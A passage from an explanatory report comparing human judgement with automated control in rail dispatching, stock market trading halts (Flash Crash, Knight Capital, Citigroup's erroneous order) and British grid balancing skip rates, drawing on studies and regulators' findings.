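About two-thirds of the improvement over manual work came with auto-routes, which don't decide which train goes first. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the manual scores may have been worse because setting routes takes time, not because the signallers chose badly. The same could be true at Norfolk Southern, where Auto Router also took over setting routes.

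The signallers could also override ARS indirectly, by placing "reminders". A reminder is an on-screen marker that blocks a signal or a piece of track, mainly to keep trains away from a hazard. Signallers spent nearly five times as long placing reminders under ARS as they did with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues concluded that signallers commonly use reminders to steer the software. The reminder stops ARS from using the route it would otherwise choose, and the signaller then either lets ARS continue or sets another route by hand.

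Six signallers are enough to support some of these findings. Each worked at all three levels, so differences in skill matter less, and both automated levels beat manual work by more than chance would easily explain. The three-point gap between ARS and auto-routes is much less certain. Two of the six scored higher with auto-routes, so at most four did better with ARS. If the two levels were equally good, four or more would still do better with ARS about a third of the time.

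The experiment can't show whether the signallers' interventions helped. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so nobody knows how well each level did after the platform closed. Balfe and colleagues didn't measure how often ARS was wrong during the disruption either. And 15 minutes is too short for the delays from a closed platform to develop fully.

### One dispatcher against the software

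In *Evaluation of Dispatching Algorithms in a Railway Lab Under Realistic Conditions*, Liebhold (2024) compared a program called OptDis with an experienced dispatcher. The trains were physical models in RWTH Aachen University's railway laboratory, which represents about 100 kilometres of line with eleven stations and junctions. Liebhold ran 20 test cases with set delays, each once with OptDis in charge and once with the dispatcher.

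OptDis searched for a new plan every minute, usually taking less than five seconds. The dispatcher had six screens, which showed the predicted conflicts but not how to solve them. Liebhold weighted the delays by type of train, so a minute lost by a high-speed train counted about 12.5 times as much as one lost by a local train. The table shows how much the total delay grew or shrank between the start and end of the trains' journeys.

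| Traffic | Test cases | Change in weighted delay with OptDis | Change in weighted delay with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 9 trains an hour | 5 | −53% | −45% |
| Heavy: 18 trains an hour | 5 | −10% | +26% |
| Heavy, with more trains on the busiest tracks | 10 | −29% | −0.5% |

OptDis did better than the dispatcher in 18 of the 20 cases, but often only slightly. Among the ten cases with the densest traffic, three account for 86% of the difference between them. In the other seven, the results were fairly close, and the dispatcher did better in one. The average gap therefore reflects a few bad sessions more than a consistent weakness in the dispatcher's decisions.

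The dispatcher's own account suggests that things went wrong because, in busy periods, he or she often noticed a conflict too late to act on it and neglected a quieter branch line while watching the high-speed trains.

Four conflicts that Liebhold deliberately set up support this explanation. In three, the dispatcher and OptDis achieved equally good punctuality, though not always in the same way. In the fourth, OptDis held a late freight train at a station so that an intercity train could go first. The dispatcher noticed the conflict after the freight train had passed the station, and the intercity train lost four minutes.

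The test also favoured the software in two ways. OptDis planned to minimise the same weighted delay that Liebhold used to judge the results, while the dispatcher followed a rougher rule of protecting the faster passenger trains. The model railway also had no crowded platforms or sick drivers, so the dispatcher had almost no local information to contribute. The results show which plans better when both have the same facts, but not whether a dispatcher should override OptDis after learning something missing from its data.

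Liebhold used only one dispatcher, so another might have done much better or worse. OptDis also could not cancel a train, turn it back early or send it through different stations. Liebhold considers such measures crucial in some situations and would add them before using the program on a real railway.

### Where two dispatchers' areas meet

In these experiments, one person or program controlled the whole area, but real networks divide the work. In 2010, the Netherlands had a main control centre in Utrecht, four regional centres and thirteen traffic control offices, each responsible for several dispatching areas. A dispatcher ran each area, and network dispatchers coordinated them. *Centralized versus distributed systems to reschedule trains in two dispatching areas* (Corman, D'Ariano and colleagues, 2010) examines what can go wrong between neighbouring areas and how to prevent it.

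In one example, a slow train is late and a fast train is close behind it. The best plan for the whole line holds the slow train for 35 time units and lets the fast one go first. When two areas are planned separately, the best plan for each sends the slow train first, and the fast train loses 50 time units stuck behind it.

In another example, two trains approach each other from opposite sides of the border between two areas and need the same piece of track. Under each area's plan, its own train goes first. Either plan would work alone, but together they cause a deadlock, with the trains facing each other and neither able to proceed.

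Corman and colleagues prevent this with limits at the border. Both areas must agree on the order of the trains there, and for every train that crosses,

entry time into the next area ≥ exit time from the previous area.

Each area first makes its own plan and sends the coordinator only what concerns the border. The coordinator draws an arrow from one train movement to another whenever an area's plan requires the first to happen before the second. In the deadlock, one area's arrows lead from the first train to the second and the other area's lead back, forming a loop in which each train would have to go before the other. Corman and colleagues proved that workable local plans are compatible exactly when there is no such loop.

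If there is a conflict, the coordinator sets an order or an earliest entry time at the border, and both areas plan again. Trains going the same way keep the order in which they left the previous area. When trains are going opposite ways, the first to reach the border goes first. Each area can arrange everything else freely, and the coordinator doesn't need the details.

Corman and colleagues tested this on computer models of the lines around Utrecht Central station, with up to 80 trains an hour and 540 combinations of delays and closed platforms. The plans for the different areas took no more than two rounds of planning on average to become consistent with each other, and they eventually did so in every case.

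A central solver would do at least as well as two local ones if it had unlimited time, but here it had 60 seconds. With every platform open, knock-on delay averaged 1.6 seconds under both central and divided planning. With 55% of the platform tracks closed, it averaged 64 seconds under central planning and 43 under divided planning. The central solver had run out of time, and its plans were no better than letting trains go in the order they arrived.

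DB InfraGO still divides its network into areas small enough for ADA-PMB to solve within a minute, even though computers have become much faster since 2010.

Lippes (2024) found more mixed results in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Distributed Rail Traffic Management under Moving-Block Signalling*. Lippes simulated a large part of the network in the province of Noord-Brabant, with signalling that let trains run as close together as their braking distances allow. Divided planning found a workable plan in 1,202 of 1,208 runs and was faster than central planning in 98% of cases. In 78% of cases, it caused no more total delay at stations than central planning did.

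In Lippes's runs, divided planning did worse than central planning more often as the initial delays grew, but at Utrecht its advantage was greatest in the worst disruptions. Time may explain the difference. In Noord-Brabant the central solver needed only about 15 seconds more on average, so it could probably finish most of its plans. Lippes also designed the coordination to find a workable plan, with little attention to whether it was the best one.

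No human dispatchers took part in either study, and Corman and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to how dispatchers coordinate their decisions. But the same limits could apply to people. A dispatcher could reorder trains within an area as long as they still reached the border in the agreed order and on time. In the earlier single-track example, a deadline for the passenger train at the junction would have ruled out sending the freight train first, unless the passenger train was already too late to meet it.

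Such limits work only if they are up to date. When ADA-PMB changes the order of trains in one German area, it passes the new arrival times to the neighbouring area, which uses them in its next plan. No information goes back, and the areas don't finish their calculations at the same moment, so Zieger and Richta expect that the plans may take several rounds to settle. A dispatcher who swaps two trains close to a border may therefore leave the neighbour working from the old order for a minute or more.

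## What do trading halts show about stopping a network instead of steering it?

Stock exchanges have halted trading many times, sometimes everywhere at once and sometimes in one place while the rest carried on. A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move past a set limit. Its record is evidence about stops, which halt an action without choosing a new plan, but it is not direct evidence about human judgement because no person decides to trigger it.

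A stock market also has no central coordinator. Thousands of traders and programs make their own plans, and prices link those plans, much as Hayek described. But the market's parts depend on each other as closely as trains on a single track, and a fall in one product can set off selling in another within seconds.

### How US halts work

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its closing level on the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% thresholds apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day.

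Trading in each stock restarts with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a firm called a designated market maker runs the auction electronically, or by hand if conditions require. People can therefore take part in the restart, even though the stop is automatic.

Price bands do a similar job for single stocks. The exchanges forbid trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares. A large company's stock that has averaged $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Unless buyers take those shares or the sellers withdraw them in that time, trading pauses for five minutes.

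Most countdowns end without a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 97,195 countdowns and 10,763 pauses, a ratio of 11%. That is about 43 pauses on an average day. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, saw no need to change the price bands. Its counts can't show what prices would have done without the rule.

### The Flash Crash

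On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official report came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it.

Worries about European debt had already pushed the market down that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with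 programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The program mistakenly treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had started passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone called for selling about 2,400 more contracts. Meanwhile, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

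At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund company's program was still selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast. A shortage of buyers therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the sale, and the pause gave buyers a moment to return.

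CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The SEC and CFTC also cited the pause as an example of an effective halt. The timing is consistent with this, but prices could have started to recover then anyway.

Trading in many individual stocks then got worse. Trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and the fall in the E-Mini set off many of them at once. Staff had to work out whether the price data were correct, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

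With so few buyers left, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Each firm had good reason to pause, and the SEC and CFTC noted that one firm's withdrawal may hardly affect the market. The damage came from many firms withdrawing together. Dispatchers could cause the same problem if one false alarm led them all to hold their trains, even though any one of those stops alone would have caused a delay of only a few minutes.

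### When one exchange slows and the others carry on

When CME paused trading in the E-Mini, sellers had nowhere else to sell it. The NYSE also had a safeguard on 6 May that slowed or paused trading in a stock after a sharp price move, but the same stocks traded on other exchanges that did not slow down.

Suppose sellers want to sell 1,000 shares immediately. Buyers on the NYSE would take 600 at about $40, and buyers on other exchanges would take 400. If the NYSE slows trading and the sellers wait, new buyers may arrive and the price may hold. If the sellers send all 1,000 shares to the other exchanges, the last 600 go to anyone who has left a bid far below $40.

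The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports two views of how the trading slowdowns affected prices. Some market participants thought that orders had moved to other exchanges, where they pushed prices down further. Others thought the slowdowns had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report left the question open. Simply comparing the stocks whose trading slowed with the rest would not settle it, because a stock had to be moving sharply to trigger a slowdown.

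Another partial stop occurred shortly before 2:40, a few minutes before the crash, when two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca. Exchanges are allowed to do this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. NYSE Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares or other assets and trade like a stock. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were ETFs. The cut-off may have contributed to these falls by separating sellers from buyers, but ETFs had other weaknesses that day, including automatic sell orders from small investors.

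The case for stopping every venue at once is plausible, though 6 May doesn't prove it. Regulators still acted on it in June 2010, when they introduced a five-minute pause across all US markets for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The current price bands later replaced that pause.

Closing a railway junction is like the CME pause if trains have no other route. If the coordinator can divert them onto a line that is nearly full, closing the junction is more like the NYSE slowdown, and the dispatcher needs to know how much room that line has.

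### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after the opening, too little to halt the whole market. Instead, the price bands paused trading in individual securities. SEC staff counted 1,278 of these pauses in 471 stocks and funds, about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

These pauses applied on every exchange, so sellers could not sell a paused stock elsewhere. But a pause could stop one security while others tied to it kept trading. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do that safely while the fund or some of its holdings are paused, and several ETFs fell much further than the shares they held.

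China's market-wide rule lasted four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January 2016 the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the halt it took only about two minutes to reach 7%. Much the same had happened on 4 January. The authorities suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and added to volatility.

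US stock markets halted all trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. On 9 March the S&P 500 reached the 7% fall that triggers a halt at 9:34 a.m., according to Fortune (2020). Stock futures had already fallen 4.89% overnight and hit their own limit, which distorted prices before the opening. A limit on futures alone could not stop people from wanting to sell, and some sellers probably waited for the stock market to open.

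None of the four US halts led to a second one the same day. Halts lasted 15 minutes in both the US and China, so their length doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, while China's were only two apart, which left little room to trade before the market closed for the day. Individual investors also dominate trading in China, and the news was different, so the gap may be only part of the explanation.

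The US halts did not reverse the falls either. The index closed 9.5% down on 12 March 2020 and 12% down on 16 March. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the missing buyers returned within minutes, but in March 2020 companies had become less valuable, and a pause could not change that. After the Flash Crash, a joint advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported.

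### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also lead traders to sell early, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund must sell some shares by the end of the day. Selling them in a hurry costs 0.3% of their value. Waiting costs nothing if the market stays open, but 3% if a halt comes first and prices reopen lower. The fund loses less on average by selling now if the chance of a halt is above 10%. Its sale pushes the index closer to the threshold for a halt, so another fund that put the chance at 8% may now put it at 11% and sell too.

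*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. With the circuit breaker, as prices near the threshold for a halt, they swing much more widely, trading surges, and sharp falls become more likely relative to sharp rises. The rule therefore makes prices more likely to fall far enough to trigger a halt. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also found that the circuit breaker tends to lower share prices. Whether investors end up better or worse off overall depends on the circumstances.

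Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions. Another study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), examined stocks approaching their own upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those limits grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The study offers limited support for a theory about panic selling because it covered only a small group of stocks, and those stocks were rising.

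Other evidence suggests that limits do not draw prices towards them. In 1997 the economists Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook examined US Treasury bond futures on days when overnight news had moved prices close to the daily limit. Prices tended to turn back slightly instead of continuing towards it. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a halt, though it closed only one percentage point short. That is weak evidence against a magnet effect, because the threshold no longer applied after 3:25 p.m. and late sellers had no halt to fear.

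The effect is hard to measure because the bad news that brings prices near a threshold also makes them volatile. A fair comparison needs equally bad news with no threshold nearby, so Chen and colleagues built a model.

If the magnet effect is real, the choice of trigger matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt tied to volatility has milder side effects than one tied to a price level. CME's safeguard instead acts when the latest trade would set off a chain of automatic orders large enough to move the E-Mini more than six points, roughly half a percent on 6 May. Traders can see how far the index is from a 7% fall, but they can't see one another's automatic orders, so they presumably find it harder to rush to trade before CME's safeguard acts.

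A control room could have the same problem. If airlines know that a supervisor closes a sector once it holds 20 aircraft, the airline with the nineteenth flight has a reason to hurry to get in before it closes.

### What floor traders contribute

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 but kept operating electronically. Unlike these halts, the closure made it possible to test what people add to a market that computers mostly run, because any loss of quality could come from the absence of people.

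*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares stocks that lost their floor traders when the trading floor closed with similar stocks that the closure did not affect. Suppose the gap between buying and selling prices rose from 10 cents to 14 in the first group and from 10 cents to 13 in the second. The method would attribute three cents of the first group's increase to the general turmoil and one cent to the closure.

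Brogaard and colleagues found that the gap widened and pricing errors grew. Pricing errors are temporary differences between a stock's price and its estimated true value. The University at Buffalo (2023) reported that they increased by 2% to 6%, so an average error of 10 cents would become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. This is small for any one trade but adds up across a large exchange.

The comparison removes shocks that affected both groups equally, but not those that hit the NYSE's companies harder, and there were many shocks in late March 2020. Brogaard and colleagues therefore also studied two partial reopenings of the floor, whose differences helped them look for the cause. The first began on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

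According to Roesch, floor traders help because they pass on information in person that electronic trading doesn't carry, and because their clients give them some freedom over how to buy and sell. They seem to improve prices by using local information to decide how to trade, which is closer to local re-planning than to stopping the network.

The result is encouraging for human judgement, but less so for a train dispatcher's. A floor trader who buys too much sees the price rise and can slow down, while a dispatcher who sends a freight train first may never see the delay this causes at the next junction. The study also measured what floor traders contribute as a group and did not examine cases in which a trader rejected a computer's decision.

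### Knight Capital's repair

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an attempt to repair the system made the losses worse.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the system's eight servers. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old code. The old code no longer received the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

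The server had only 212 customer orders to process, but it kept sending orders to the exchanges for about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in over 4 million transactions. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

While the orders kept flowing, the technology team tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to run the old program too, which made the problem worse.

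The team knew something was wrong, which was enough to justify disconnecting the system from the market. Repairing it while it ran also required knowing which server was at fault and why. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

The losses averaged about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. Suppose disconnecting for ten minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, an invented figure. If the fault was real, disconnecting would have saved about $100 million, for a net gain of $99 million. The break-even rule from the single-track example then gives a threshold of 1%, so staff should have disconnected the system even if they thought a false alarm was far more likely than a real fault.

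### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of them. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final message that showed the remaining value, about $196 billion.

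| Step | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation message | None | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading program | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Trader's cancellation at 9:10 a.m. | The rest, after sales of $1.4 billion | None |

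The trader's override removed stops that software had imposed, whereas an override in a control room usually imposes a stop. The trader also made the last stop by cancelling the order 14 minutes after placing it.

The trading program spread the order over the whole day, which left time for the cancellation. Even so, a European share index fell about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) added a fine of £33.9 million.

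The FCA blamed the controls as well as the trader's mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, but London had none. A person who gets 711 warnings at once, most of them off the screen, is unlikely to find the one that matters. A hard limit on the total would have stopped the order without anyone having to read the warnings.

Other staff were supposed to watch for bad trades, but the trader reacted first. It was a UK public holiday, and a desk that mainly monitored clients' orders was covering for the team that watched internal ones. That desk did not pass on the alerts it received. A separate monitoring team, whose system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

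Longer trading hours will probably leave more periods with few people watching. In May 2026 US exchanges proposed temporary price bands for overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) reports that the bands would apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and that the exchanges expected preparations for overnight trading to begin on 6 December.

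Price bands depend only on price, so they apply equally to orders from AI systems and from people, but they can miss an AI system that trades far too much at ordinary prices. Knight's faulty orders reached 154 stocks, but the SEC found that they made up over a fifth of trading and helped to move the price by more than 5% in only 75 of them. In the others, Knight itself would probably have had to notice the fault and disconnect.

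## Why do grid engineers depart from the optimised dispatch, and when must they?

Grid engineers in Britain often buy power from one source when a cheaper one is available. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the country's grid, publishes how often this happens. Much of what the figures record results from the software, from duties that a list of prices doesn't reflect, and from how NESO counts these cases, rather than from people overriding a plan.

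### Merit order and skips

Supply and demand on a grid must match every second. In Britain, power companies trade until shortly before delivery, and NESO then corrects any remaining imbalance. Each power station or battery (a "unit") submits an offer, its price for supplying more power, and a bid, its price for supplying less. Merit-order dispatch means taking the cheapest unit first, then the next cheapest, until the need is met.

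The network limits which units count as available. On a windy day Scotland produces more power than the lines to England can carry. NESO then pays Scottish wind farms to produce less and English gas-fired power stations to produce more, even though wind is cheaper.

A skip occurs when NESO accepts one unit and passes over a cheaper one that it could have used. The skip rate is the share of balancing volume for which this happens. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example with eleven blocks of 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The control room needs five blocks and takes numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It skips 3 and 4, which are among the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%.

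The skip rate doesn't measure how much the skips cost. With the same 40% skip rate, the control room would have paid £8 more than it had to if each block cost £1 more than the one before it, and £160 more if each cost £20 more.

NESO calculates the rate every five minutes, after excluding power that it thinks engineers could not have used, such as power from units that need more than half an hour's notice. Without any exclusions, NESO counted 14,500 gigawatt-hours (GWh) skipped against 22,600 GWh accepted, a rate of 64%. With the exclusions used for the headline rate, it counted 2,000 GWh skipped against 5,000 GWh accepted, a rate of 40%.

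### The British record

The skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. The average rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. Over the same period, the rate for pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, fell from 59% to 49%, according to the UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap 2026 update* (2026).

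In 2024, battery developers complained that the control room passed over their batteries even when they were the cheapest and fastest option (Green, 2024, *UK’s Electricity System Operator ‘underusing’ battery storage to solve network constraints*). One likely reason is that instructing thirty small batteries one at a time takes an engineer more work than calling on a single large gas power station. German dispatchers similarly let recommendations lapse when each one needed a telephone call.

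In December 2023 NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that chooses among batteries and small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily volume of battery power that NESO dispatched rose by 425% and the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347%, according to NESO's *Skip rates*. NESO also put an engineer on battery dispatch around the clock and gave the control room a live display of skips. The control room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or nearly five a minute, so such tools probably matter more than persuasion.

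The improvement did not last through the summer. NESO had set itself a target of a 30% average skip rate for January to June 2026 (Dyke, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, 2026). From January to May the rate stayed between 29% and 31%, about ten percentage points lower than a year earlier (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, 2026). It then rose to 35% in June, which brought the six-month average to 31%, and to 39% in July. The July rate was only 2.4 percentage points below that of July 2025 (NESO, *Incentives July 2026 Report*, 2026).

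The skip rate can rise without the engineers' decisions getting worse. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much extra power in the summer of 2026 as in the previous summer, while NESO took almost exactly the same amount in both. Suppose two new batteries join the eleven blocks in the example, both cheaper than block 1. If the engineers take the same five blocks as before, they miss a chance to save money, and the rate rises from 40% to 60% because they now skip both batteries and block 3.

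NESO put the cost of skips in 2025 at about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5% of what it spent on balancing energy. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats every five minutes separately and assumes perfect foresight, so it can use the same battery repeatedly without allowing time for it to recharge. Limiting each battery to one full cycle a day cuts the estimate by about a quarter, according to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the figures for January to September, taking NESO's price and volume data as given, and agreed that they were accurate but likely to overstate the cost.

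### What causes the skips

NESO spent months looking for the causes and finished testing the main ones in April 2026. Its *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* (RCA means root-cause analysis) covers 25 hypotheses. NESO tested them by looking for correlations and then fitting statistical models meant to separate cause from coincidence.

| Suspected cause | Effect on skips |
|---|---|
| Units that provide mandatory frequency response | Strong |
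| Units with contracts to provide reserve | Strong |
| Division of units into zones | Strong |
| Spare capacity kept before the daily peak | Moderate |
| Advice from the older dispatch software | Moderate |
| Features of the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Decisions of individual engineers | Weak |
| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak |

No single cause explains most skips, and the bar for calling a cause "strong" is fairly low. A cause could qualify by changing the skip rate by more than 2% or by affecting more than 5% of the volume skipped or taken out of order. "Weak" meant less than 0.5% of the skip rate or less than 1% of that volume. NESO also looked at correlations and used judgement where the measures disagreed.

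Frequency response mainly affects how the skip rate is measured. The grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the frequency drops when a power station fails. Some units therefore run below full output so that they can increase output within seconds. Suppose block 3 in the example was holding back for this purpose, and the control room took block 9 only to get it ready to do the same. If NESO leaves both blocks out of the calculation, the control room needed four blocks and took 1, 2, 5 and 6, when the cheapest four were 1, 2, 4 and 5. The skip rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though the engineers made the same decisions.

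A battery under a reserve contract must stand ready for a sudden failure. It may be the cheapest source of power now, but an engineer who uses it cannot call on it if a failure comes. NESO also decided to exclude this reserved volume from the calculation.

The dispatch software groups units into zones by area or type, such as North, South, Wind and Battery, to spread the work and suit the algorithm. These zones don't match the places where lines are full. Suppose the control room requests 60 MW from the South zone and 40 MW from the Battery zone. The last unit used in the South zone costs £95 per MWh, while a unit at £80 sits unused in the Battery zone. The cheaper unit has been skipped, even though each zone's units were dispatched in merit order.

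The skip rate doesn't measure how often engineers follow the software's advice. An engineer who accepts all of the advice can still produce skips, and one who rejects it in favour of a cheaper unit removes a skip. Even when an engineer does depart from the cheapest plan, the reason may be a limit that the plan or the metric leaves out. NESO estimated in January 2026 that at least 21% would remain under its method of counting, whatever the control room did. A manager who pressed engineers to bring the rate towards zero would be pushing them to use up their reserves.

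NESO compared anonymised engineers and found a weak relationship between skips and total experience, and a moderate one for engineers with fewer shifts in the data. It attached "clear limitations" to both findings. This kind of comparison can identify an engineer who skips more than colleagues do, but it will miss a habit they all share. If everyone keeps spare capacity before the evening peak, the engineers will look alike, however much that choice affects skips. The moderate effect of spare capacity suggests that the engineers share some judgement.

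NESO was also analysing itself, with help from a consultancy it had hired, and it is convenient for the organisation being measured to find fault with the measuring method. In January NESO rated buying power to replace curtailed wind as a weak cause and creating reserve as a moderate one, but by April it had swapped the two ratings. NESO publishes enough data for battery owners to recalculate the skip rates, but the data list units rather than engineers, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison between staff.

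### When the cheapest unit raises the total cost

Engineers sometimes skip a battery because using it would cost more overall. This happens when the battery sits behind a power line that is already at capacity, as many batteries in Scotland do.

Suppose such a battery is due to export 25 MWh in the next half-hour. NESO can pay the battery £5 per MWh to stop, or pay a wind farm £10 per MWh to produce less. Either way, it must buy 25 MWh of gas power in England at £100 per MWh. Stopping the battery costs £2,625 in total and reducing the wind farm's output costs £2,750, so the battery comes first in merit order.

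But the battery still has its 25 MWh. In the worked example in *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, the owner sells the same energy again for delivery two hours later. If the line is still full by then, NESO has to stop the battery again and buy more gas power. In the example's invented figures, this costs another £2,625, after an initial saving of £125. Stopping the battery first is therefore cheaper only if the chance of paying a second time is below about 5%, and these constraints often last for hours or even days. Curtailing the wind farm doesn't start this cycle, because a wind farm can't save its power for later.

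Ofgem notes that battery owners will often pay NESO for the chance to sell their power twice, so nearly all the cost comes from the replacement gas. Ofgem does not treat this as misconduct in itself. Owners follow a single national price, which can be high even in areas with too much power. This is an example of Lipsey's second-best problem, because choosing the cheapest unit no longer gives the lowest total cost when another price in the system is wrong.

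NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026) estimates that this re-trading added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to costs in 2025. At £2.9 million a month, skips cost about £35 million over the same year. The two estimates cover different actions, because the cost of skips leaves out actions taken to relieve full lines. Still, following the price order in one part of the market appears to have cost more than departing from it in the rest.

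Engineers who see this coming sometimes leave the battery alone, which NESO records as a skip, while others use it. NESO acknowledged that the control room's decisions were inconsistent and left battery owners unsure what to expect. In August 2026 it proposed a standing rule for areas with too much power, under which engineers would reduce generation first, then battery exports, and only then pay batteries to charge. The rule would make the engineers' occasional override part of the plan, much like the rules agreed in advance in Marschak's team theory. A consultation on the options closed on 26 November.

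Battery owners stand to lose income under such a rule, and the public might lose out too. Modo Energy argues that excluding these batteries from the balancing market would remove most of their benefit to it, leaving only about £11 million. NESO also considered giving engineers a live estimate of the cost of re-trading so they could judge each case, but concluded that current technology can't predict the market's behaviour in real time.

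### Where AI comes in

Most of the software that dispatches power in Britain uses conventional optimisation. A review that NESO commissioned in 2025 recommended preparing the control room for AI, on the grounds that the complexity of the work "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". It proposed starting modestly, with cleaner data, language models for business procedures, and tools that fill in reports and check them for errors.

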